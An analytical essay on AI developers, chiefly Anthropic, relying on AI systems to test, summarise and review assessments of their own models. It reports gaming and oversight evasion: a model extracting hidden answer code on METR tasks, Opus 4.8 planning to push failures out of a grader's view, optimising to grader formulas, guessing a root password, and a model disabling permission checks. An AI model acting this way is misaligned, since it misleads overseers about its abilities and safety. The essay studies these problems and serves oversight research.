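# Developers' reliance on AI systems' unverifiable analyses of their own capabilities and risks

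## How a developer assesses a new model

Companies that build large AI models test each one before release to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, and whether either makes it too dangerous to train further, use inside the company or sell. Staff write up the results, and senior people base their decisions on the write-up. AI systems now do part of this work by writing test questions, repairing the testing software, marking answers and reading records too long for any person to get through. Often the system doing this belongs to the same family as the model under test, and sometimes it is the same model. The company then relies on analyses of its AI that its own staff may be unable to check.

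The *assessed model* is the model whose abilities and risks are being analysed, and an *analysing system* is any AI that produces part of the analysis.

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and discloses more about its practice than other developers do. The other developers' silence is not evidence about their practice either way. The general approach is fairly common, though. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

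### One assessment, start to finish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a report describing the developer's tests of the model and its decision to release it. Stronger models have followed, but this release is a good example because Anthropic explained in the card who did what in the assessment.

A developer starts with a list of dangers and, for each, a threshold that would call for stronger protections. For Opus 4.6 these came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Two thresholds mattered most. A model would cross "AI R&D-4" if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would cross "CBRN-4" if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing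 either would oblige the company to add safeguards, which it groups into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy set no formal threshold for hacking.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could do a researcher's job, so staff write smaller tasks to stand in for it. These tasks are called *capability evaluations*, and they test what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For AI research, Anthropic's tasks included building a compiler, forecasting a time series and training a language model. Anthropic treats them as "rule-out" evaluations because a model that fails tasks easier than the job cannot do the job, but passing them does not show that it can.

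Good tests take a lot of work to build and run. In Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), staff recalled that eight people had spent six months, or about two person-years in total, developing a single test of social bias. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to get it running. Some of the company's models scored zero for bias because they weren't answering the questions. Those scores looked excellent until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering.

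Testing a model also requires software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives the model tasks and tools and records what it does. The choice of harness affects scores considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that when Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% with one harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On one AI-research task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Every score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a bad harness can make a capable model look weak.

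The developer then runs the tests. Anthropic tested several *snapshots* of Opus 4.6, copies from different points in its training. It included some "helpful-only" versions, which had no safeguards or harmlessness training, because a refusal can look like an inability. Different snapshots did best in different domains, and to be cautious, the company counted the best score that any of them reached. Models' results also vary between attempts, so testers repeat the tests. The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench took 1,335 runs. Each run produces a *transcript*, a full record of the session that includes the model's tool use and any visible reasoning.

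Ordinary code can grade an answer that is a number or a working program. A research plan or a slide deck needs a rubric (a list of what a good answer contains) and someone or something to apply it. An *automated grader* marks answers without a person, and is often an AI model. Automated graders can fail good answers and pass bad ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model from September. It warns that the automatic scoring of a DNA-design test might reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus. Human graders aren't fully reliable either. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, the mark for offering nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

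Some dangers depend on what a person can achieve with the model's help. Testers measure this in a *human uplift trial*, where they compare the results of people who attempt a task with the model to those of people who have an older model or none. In an expert trial on biology, Opus 4.6 helped participants slightly less than Opus 4.5 did, and it still made errors that would have ruined the procedures. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the CBRN-4 threshold, but said this was less clear than it would like, partly because it knows little about the people who might attempt an attack.

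An *alignment assessment* examines a model's inclinations, such as whether it deceives its users, cheats on tasks or exceeds its permissions, while a capability evaluation examines its abilities. Fixed questions reveal little about inclinations, so developers stage situations. In an automated audit, an *investigator model* simulates the user and the setting as it leads the assessed model through a scenario. A *judge model* then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception or cooperation with misuse. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated audits over thousands of transcripts, reviewed training data and collected reports from staff who had tried the model. A person or an AI system then had to reduce this material to a few findings. The findings for Opus 4.6 were fairly mild. The model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and it had become better at finishing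 suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

Developers assess a new model by *testing* it with set tasks and staged scenarios, and by *monitoring* how it behaves in real use. Testers can create dangerous situations that no user has produced yet, while monitoring picks up behaviour that no tester thought to stage, though only after it has happened. Developers still use monitoring results in their assessments. By monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model had worked around safety filters, broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks disabled.

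Three specialist teams at Anthropic (Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel) evaluated Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings in a capabilities report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, critiqued it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the RSP, and to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. After the company consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report and the stress-testing team commented again. The officer and Amodei then decided that Opus 4.6 crossed neither threshold and released it under the ASL-3 safeguards.

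The decision on AI research was closer than this suggests. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule out the threshold easily, so the tests no longer settled the question. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought it might already come close with sufficiently powerful tools. Such a small survey is weak evidence for ruling out a catastrophic-risk threshold, and Anthropic (2026) more or less conceded this, explaining that it did not want to rely on such subjective assessments alone and so had also written a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought the process was "breaking down", and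 doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

### What the later policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the RSP that same month. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to do the latter alone. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

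Anthropic has also dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels of capability. It says a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. The company considers the old lists too rigid, which may well be right, but the change puts more weight on analysis. Judging such an argument takes more skill than checking a list of controls, which an outsider can do.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds, and its table of them no longer mentions an entry-level researcher. Models now reach the threshold for automated AI research when they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms.

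A system card still accompanies each release, and every three to six months the company also publishes a *Risk Report* on all its deployed models and some internal ones. Subject experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The written procedure calls for "comprehensive internal feedback" but names no team to supply it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. Outside reviewers also examine the reports. METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed part of the first one in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that the section did not adequately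 support its conclusion.

A developer can stop before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review process that comes before a model's internal use. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei proposed in an essay of 30 November that the law require a risk assessment before training or internal deployment begins. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic had held back by then. Mathur reports that it moved the training of its next model from November to January, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

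### Why developers automate, and where

The most obvious reason developers rely on AI systems to assess a new model is the volume of transcripts. Developers test multiple snapshots of the model on many tasks and run each task repeatedly. Every run produces a transcript that someone should read.

Releases also come fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, the card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, each less than six weeks after the last. The bias test that took eight people half a year would not have been finished in time for any of these four releases.

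A test is *saturated* when models score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Given 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in that field. Replacement tests have to be harder, which tends to mean longer tasks, longer transcripts and answers that fewer people are qualified to mark. Developers therefore need new tests more often, and each one takes longer to grade by hand.

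AI systems help with all of this. As early as 2023, Anthropic was using models to write multiple-choice tests in minutes rather than the days or months people needed, although it still relied on people to verify them. By October 2026, it had gone much further in automating the search for *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company used an automated system to meet its goal of having an in-house method at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined.

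Review can also be automated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. The rules reserve only the final decision for named people.

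| Stage | Work an AI system can do there |
|---|---|
| Risks and thresholds | Suggest dangers to consider; company officers propose the policy and the board approves it |
| Test tasks | Write questions and scenarios |
| Test software | Write code and fix bugs, as Opus 4.6 did for its own tests |
| Runs | Lead the assessed model through a scenario, as investigator model |
| Grading | Apply a rubric, as automated grader or judge model |
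| Transcripts | Read, flag and summarise |
| Report | Analyse results and draft text |
| Review | Look for errors and omissions in the draft |
| Decision | None formally; at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |

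## What makes an analysis unverifiable, and when reliance becomes dependence

Developers can still check some of the work they delegate to an AI system. If the system repairs a broken test harness, an engineer can run the harness to see whether it works. But if the system reads several hundred thousand transcripts and reports that nothing in them is alarming, no one can check that claim as quickly.

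An analysis is *unverifiable* for a person if, with the time, skill and access they have, they cannot confirm its conclusion without trusting its source. To confirm it, they need enough grounds of their own to accept it even from a source they had no reason to trust, but they don't need to be certain.

Whether an analysis is unverifiable depends on who is checking it, what resources they have and when they need the answer, so calling it unverifiable is incomplete without specifying all three. An Anthropic engineer with a free month may be able to confirm a result that the chief executive, who has to make a release decision by Friday, must take on trust.

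### Unchecked, uncertain, secret and opaque

Often an analysis is unchecked rather than unverifiable. For example, anyone who had read the models' answers could have seen what was wrong with the scores on Anthropic's early bias test.

Uncertain conclusions can be checkable too. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives that forecast.

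When a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can't confirm its results, although its staff may be able to. Publishing the data would let outsiders check the results, but it wouldn't help staff who already have every transcript and no time to read them.

Unverifiability can also be confused with *opacity*. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations, introduced the idea of epistemic opacity. The blog post *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering* describes it as a decision-maker's inability to follow, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known output. Large language models are opaque in this sense because neither their users nor their engineers can follow those steps as the model produces an answer.

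Philosophers disagree about what opacity is and where it comes from. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, because having too many computations to check by hand is only part of the problem. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, says that most accounts attribute opacity to a person's lack of skill, poor working practice or human limits, but argues that some opacity in machine learning has none of these causes. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats opacity as a matter of degree. Verifiability also seems to come in degrees, since people can often confirm part of an analysis.

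An opaque process can still produce a checkable result. Nobody can follow how a language model finds the factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. Conversely, a forecast from a two-line formula is transparent but may be impossible to confirm. The assessed model's opacity hinders checking mainly when the conclusion is about the model's internal workings.

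### Why a check fails

There may be more material than anyone can review before the deadline. The checker may lack the expertise to follow the work, or the access to repeat it. The fact that would settle the question may become known only after the decision, or never. Some conclusions also depend on judgement, so two careful people can disagree about the same data without either making a mistake. These obstacles need different remedies. Extra readers, for example, help with volume but can't supply a missing fact.

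A coding task that comes with automatic tests avoids nearly all of this. Somebody can run the tests on a program an AI system wrote and know within minutes whether it passes, without having to understand the program or trust the system. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the program does its job, which is probably what they wanted to know.

METR encountered this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

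METR reports its results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures that length by how long the task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
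| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Someone with METR's data could recompute every number in the table and still not know which row to use. When a model steals the answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it can do the task. Discarding such attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice of row depends partly on the question. An employer who wants honest work should probably use the lowest figure, whereas someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means has more reason to use the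 others. The result is statistically uncertain, as the wide intervals show, and it also depends on a judgement that more data of the same kind wouldn't settle.

Volume is a simpler problem. Suppose an AI system summarises 300,000 transcripts and a person needs five minutes to read each one. Both numbers are assumptions, but Anthropic did have Claude Opus 4.7 summarise "several hundred thousand" transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8, and five minutes isn't much for a long coding session. Reading all of them would take 25,000 hours, which is twelve and a half years of full-time work for one person, or about six weeks for a hundred people. A reviewer with 100 hours could read 1,200 transcripts, or 0.4% of the total.

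Whether 100 hours is enough depends on what the summary claims. An early snapshot of Opus 4.8 once tried to guess a system's root password. If a summary reports such an attempt and identifies the transcript, a person can confirm it in five minutes. If it reports that the model often asks needless questions, a random sample of 1,200 transcripts is enough to check the claim.

The claim that nothing alarming happened in any transcript is the kind that matters most for safety, and it is much harder to confirm. A behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a thousand would appear about 300 times in the full set, yet a random sample of 1,200 would miss it entirely about 30% of the time. If it occurred in one transcript in ten thousand, the sample would miss it nearly 90% of the time.

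With enough time and money, a company could read everything, but that would not confirm a finding that a model has no hidden goals. After reviewing Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic wrote, "We did not observe any sign of unexpected coherent goals." A person with the transcripts and enough time could check that sentence because it is about what the reviewers saw. The stronger claim that the model has no such goals can't be checked this way, because nobody has an independent record of a model's goals to compare it with.

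Even a narrower question about the model's inner workings has proved hard to settle. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8's visible reasoning included speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also used a tool to decode the model's internal activity, and found signs of similar reasoning in about 0.5% of the episodes it sampled. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, acknowledges that the two figures aren't strictly comparable. It gives three possible explanations for the gap, but finds no easy way to decide between them. The visible reasoning may leave out much of the behaviour, the decoding tool may be picking up something else, or the model may be aware of graders in a mostly harmless way.

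Outsiders also have limited access. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehavior. But if a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR says no traditional pre-release evaluation could rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. That access would give METR more evidence, but still no direct record of the model's goals.

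A forecast of catastrophic risk can be checked against what happens, but only when it is too late. Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from Opus 4.8 to be "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes this verdict and argues that the lack of a disaster so far should only modestly lower anyone's estimate. The arithmetic supports him. If the risk over some period is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no catastrophe is 99.9%, and if the risk is 1 in 10, the chance is still 90%. A safe outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe against hundreds of outcomes, as listeners can with the weather forecaster's predictions.

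### Taking the analysis away

People *rely* on an analysis when they let it affect a decision. They *depend* on it when they have no substitute available in time. The way to tell the difference is to ask whether they could still decide by the same deadline without the AI analysis, and on what evidence. The evidence matters more, because a chief executive can nearly always make a decision by the deadline, even with little to base it on.

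METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of reliance without dependence. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon but got three numbers it didn't trust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the most serious level of self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. METR didn't need its own measurement to reach these conclusions, but OpenAI had supplied the other benchmark scores, which left METR relying more heavily on the company it was evaluating.

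The transcript summary is a worse case. Without it, the reviewers would have their 1,200 transcripts, plus whatever they have learned from staged scenarios and from colleagues who tried the model. They could still decide on time, but they would know nothing directly about the other 298,800 transcripts. They depend on the AI system if the case for release includes a claim about all 300,000.

This test is easy to apply too leniently. It should remove the whole model family, because replacing one Claude model with another may restore the summary without restoring an independent view. The substitute also has to exist in practice. A plan to have staff read the transcripts instead would help little if they are busy or no longer know how.

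Dependence also varies with the deadline, which a developer usually has some control over. Thirteen people could read all 300,000 transcripts in a year. When a company says it has no alternative to the AI summary, it often means that the alternatives are too slow for the schedule it has chosen.

A developer can depend on an analysis and still be able to verify it. For example, engineers may need an AI system to write a program by tomorrow, but they can still run tests on it. They may also read an unverifiable forecast and then decide on other grounds. The problem arises when a decision depends on an analysis that nobody involved can verify. They can then only *defer*, which means accepting the conclusion because of where it came from.

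### Whether deference can be reasonable

Philosophers have long studied deference, mostly to human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that deferring is often rational. He used "dependence" more broadly, for any belief whose grounds lie with someone else. On his account, a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without any evidence for it, provided they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He thought this held even if the layperson hadn't done the research and couldn't, couldn't assess the evidence, and might not understand it. He also argued that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

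One of his examples is similar in scale to the transcript problem. For a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, the team measured 300,000 events and isolated the 47 that mattered. About 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. Twelve and a half years of reading is modest by comparison, and trusting an analysis that no single person could check is not new.

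But Hardwig also insisted that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics team, that was whoever had made the measurement. When an AI system summarises transcripts that no person has read, the chain ends with the system, and the summary's accuracy depends on how well the system read them. Asking a second expert about the first only extends the reliance, as Hardwig said of human experts.

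Hardwig accepted that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for peers. He thought these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves and will discover any bias. Laypeople, who can't do this, have reason to consider all three possibilities when an AI system judges its own model family.

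Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that this kind of trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had suggested. Goldman considered a novice who has to choose between two rival experts and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and all five kinds of evidence become less useful when the expert is an AI system assessing a related system.

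Novices can use an expert's *arguments* directly if they can judge the premises and see how these support the conclusion. For example, they can read a transcript that an AI system cites. But much of an expert's argument is beyond them, so Goldman suggested that they judge indirectly, by watching which expert can answer the other's objections. This requires a rival expert, which a developer using a single analysing system doesn't have. Goldman was wary of quick, smooth replies even from people, because skilled debaters can produce them without superior knowledge. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is close to worthless as a sign of knowledge.

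*Agreement* between experts is the case Goldman worked out mathematically. Suppose that one reviewer approves a model. The weight of that approval is the probability of getting it if the model is sound, divided by the probability of getting it if the model is unsound. A second approval multiplies this weight by

P(second approves | first approves, sound) ÷ P(second approves | first approves, unsound).

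If the second reviewer is just as likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the second approval adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so a thousand disciples are no better evidence than the guru alone.

A second reviewer's approval adds little evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 4.75. Approval from a second reviewer that is equally good and fully independent would raise the multiplier to about 22.6. But if the second also approves 90% of the unsound models that the first approves, the multiplier rises only to about 5. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 as investigators in its audit of Opus 4.8, and found that they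 generally agreed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that evaluators from one family may agree because they share assumptions. Their agreement is still some evidence unless their errors coincide completely, but a novice can't tell how much.

*Appraisals* of the expert include credentials. Goldman treated these as another form of agreement, since an established authority vouches for the newcomer's methods and knowledge. For an analysing system, the obvious authority is its developer, which knows the system best but also sells it. If earlier models from the same family helped with the appraisal, the problem of shared errors returns. An outside group that ran its own tests would be a better source. Even then, a high score for analysing data wouldn't show that the system reports honestly on related models.

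Evidence about *interests* works well for judging the people involved. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that finding without knowing any oncology, and can just as easily see that an AI developer would like to release its product.

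The system's own biases, by contrast, are part of what the assessment is meant to discover. Anthropic's audit scores models for bias in favour of themselves or their developer, but Claude models do the scoring. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole research group was harder for novices to detect than an individual's financial interest, because the group's members will all corroborate one another. Models from the same family could also share a bias and corroborate one another.

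Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. Most people today couldn't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't.

An AI system can build this kind of record on questions whose answers come out soon enough. Engineers find out whether its repairs worked, and people can read the transcripts it flags. But part of the record may belong to an earlier model. Goldman thought it reasonable to extend some trust from proven experts to the people they train, but the inference is weaker from one AI model to its successor, because changes in training can alter how the new model behaves. More seriously, the answers to some questions never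 come out. A developer could spend years confirming that a system is good at finding bugs without learning whether it is any good at finding hidden goals.

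## How much of the assessment AI now does

Anthropic uses Claude models to fix bugs and to look for hidden goals. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. They used it through Claude Code, which lets a model write and run code.

The disclosure is one paragraph in a card of more than 200 pages, but it is fairly frank. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the software meant to measure its abilities. The company considered the risk small for Opus 4.6, in which it had found no dangerous goals, but was more worried about later models. It warned that if models keep improving while schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

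Anthropic didn't say how many changes there were, which tests they affected, or how closely anyone had reviewed them. "Extensively" could mean small repairs that engineers checked line by line, or a rewritten grader that someone ran twice and accepted. The difference matters because an error in test software can affect every score it produces. Analysis of the results is also harder to supervise than bug fixing, because it can omit something and still look complete.

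### A hundred hours of expert time

By May, Anthropic was giving figures for its alignment assessment of Opus 4.8. It said that experts had inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts themselves, and that it had also generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from the model's training. The work used over a hundred hours of expert time.

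These are loose figures for a release document, since "hundreds or thousands" could mean 300 or 5,000. The number of hours is more informative. If experts had spent a hundred hours only reading, they could have given 1,000 transcripts six minutes each. They may well have spent much more than a hundred hours, but reading most of the material would have taken hundreds of times that.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The Opus 4.7 tools summarised several hundred thousand of these attempts recursively, which means they summarised long texts in pieces and then summarised the summaries. They also rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each summary was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

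The tools rated summaries of the transcripts, not the transcripts themselves. If a summary left out the one odd command in a long coding session, the rating couldn't reflect it, and a researcher would have found the command only by happening to open that transcript. Anthropic gave no error rate for the summaries alongside its findings.

The main finding was that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In some episodes, it worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline score and optimised for that formula. In others, it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic was most concerned about this trend, but it described its comparison with earlier models as anecdotal. The comparison relied on staff's impressions of those models, so a reader can't tell how large the increase was.

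AI systems did even more of the work in the automated behavioural audit. People wrote most of the roughly 1,300 scenario descriptions. Two investigator models, Claude Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, each investigated every scenario, for a total of about 2,600 sessions. An investigator could write the assessed model's instructions, play its users, and invent tools and their outputs. It could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session could contain dozens of conversations. A judge model scored the results on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. If the experts had spent all of their hundred hours on the audit, they would have had a little over two minutes per session.

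Anthropic also automatically monitors most of its internal use of Claude. In one case the monitoring caught, an AI grader that saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript sent Opus 4.8 back to work as long as tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's messages and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that window.

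Anthropic also reported that the monitors had found no malicious actions, long-running deception or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance on a test). This is much harder to confirm than a single incident, as is the claim that no transcript contains anything alarming.

### Claude's review of the safety report

Since at least Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also had a Claude model review the alignment section of a system card before publication. It calls this an experimental source of additional assurance. The reviewer for Opus 4.8 was Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8.

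Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many of the company's Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of staff discussion about the assessment. The model could also assign parts of the job to subagents. Staff asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out serious concerns or fell short in some other way, and wanted high-level criticism rather than a list of typos. They also asked for a short opinion that Anthropic could publish, without commercially sensitive information, anything that might draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims the company couldn't stand behind.

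Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission. Its most serious criticism was that the draft concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders hadn't affected its outward behaviour, although no evaluation had specifically tested for *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves so as to score well in training instead of doing what the task is for. Staff had also often discussed the model's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. The model's internal activity provided some evidence that it recognised the shortcut, but the draft hadn't clearly connected that evidence with users' complaints. Finally, Mythos Preview recommended confirming that a claim about late-training transcripts was true of the version Anthropic planned to release.

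Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have reported better measurements of training-gaming, but it published the card without them. A reviewer who sees a near-final draft can still get the wording changed, though it is probably too late to have new experiments run.

The review tested whether the draft report matched what staff had been telling one another. This check is useful because a company that wants to release a product might tone down an awkward finding, and a reader who has seen its internal messages is well placed to notice. But much of what staff knew about Opus 4.8 had come from Claude's summaries and audit scores. If Opus 4.7 had overlooked some behaviour when it summarised the training transcripts, and nobody had run into it elsewhere, the behaviour would have been missing from both Slack and the draft, and the two would still have matched.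 Mythos Preview had also been one of the investigators in the audit, so it was partly reviewing a write-up of its own work.

People can check the criticisms fairly easily. For example, an employee can see whether any of the listed evaluations tests for training-gaming. But confirming that the draft contained no false statements would mean redoing the whole review.

Anthropic also disclosed, in a parenthesis, that staff had to add a note asking Claude, the reviewer, not to read discussion of earlier reviews and pointing out where it might come across some. Without the note, Claude found information about its review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one instead of starting afresh. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are different models with different problems, so a review carried over from the Opus 4.7 card is close to worthless as evidence about Opus 4.8.

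Staff presumably noticed because they could compare the two texts. Someone who saw only the later one might have found it plausible. Asking a model to avoid certain material is also a weaker precaution than removing its access, and Anthropic doesn't describe checking whether Mythos Preview complied.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5

Eight weeks later, Anthropic published comparable figures for Opus 5:

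| | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts that AI summarised | several hundred thousand | about 1.5 million |
| Model behind the summaries | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| Audit sessions | about 2,600 | about 3,200 |
| Audit scenarios built on real sessions that an automated screen selected | 23 | 163 |
| Transcripts that experts inspected | "hundreds or thousands" | "hundreds" |
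| Expert time | "over a hundred hours" | "many person-days" |
| Model that reviewed the draft | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

Claude's share of the reading grew several times over, while the human share doesn't appear to have grown, though the figures are vague. Anthropic said automatic screening covered 15% of Opus 5's reinforcement-learning transcripts, so neither people nor machines read most of them in this review.

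Claude models also read about 400 of Opus 5's training transcripts in full, and a person examined the "noteworthy" claims directly. Anthropic doesn't explain who decided which claims were noteworthy. If the models did, the person saw only the claims they had selected. Opus 4.8, which produced the summaries, had known weaknesses as a researcher. In that model's card, Anthropic had given five examples of it falling short of human researchers. Two involved fabrication, and in two others it had skipped an easy check.

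Mythos 5's review of the Opus 5 draft is the best evidence that AI review can be useful. Anthropic published Mythos 5's finding that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Mythos 5 also found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that it could pass their claims on to users without verifying them. (Mythos 5 could delegate parts of its own review to subagents.) A reviewer trying to please the company would probably have left out both findings, because they are specific and embarrassing.

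It is less clear what Anthropic did about them. The published review ends with "We made revisions in response to this review." But the card presents that sentence as part of the text Mythos 5 suggested, so it may describe what staff did or what the model expected them to do. Anthropic's list of feedback from pilot users does put overconfident claims first, but without figures. The company promised to analyse multi-agent settings and develop new measures of overconfidence.

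Both published reviews covered only the alignment section of a card, so simple errors elsewhere can still get through. The executive summary of the card for Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The difference between the two ratings matters. On 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its current rating from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

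By then Anthropic had extended the practice to its most important safety document, the August Risk Report, which included a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

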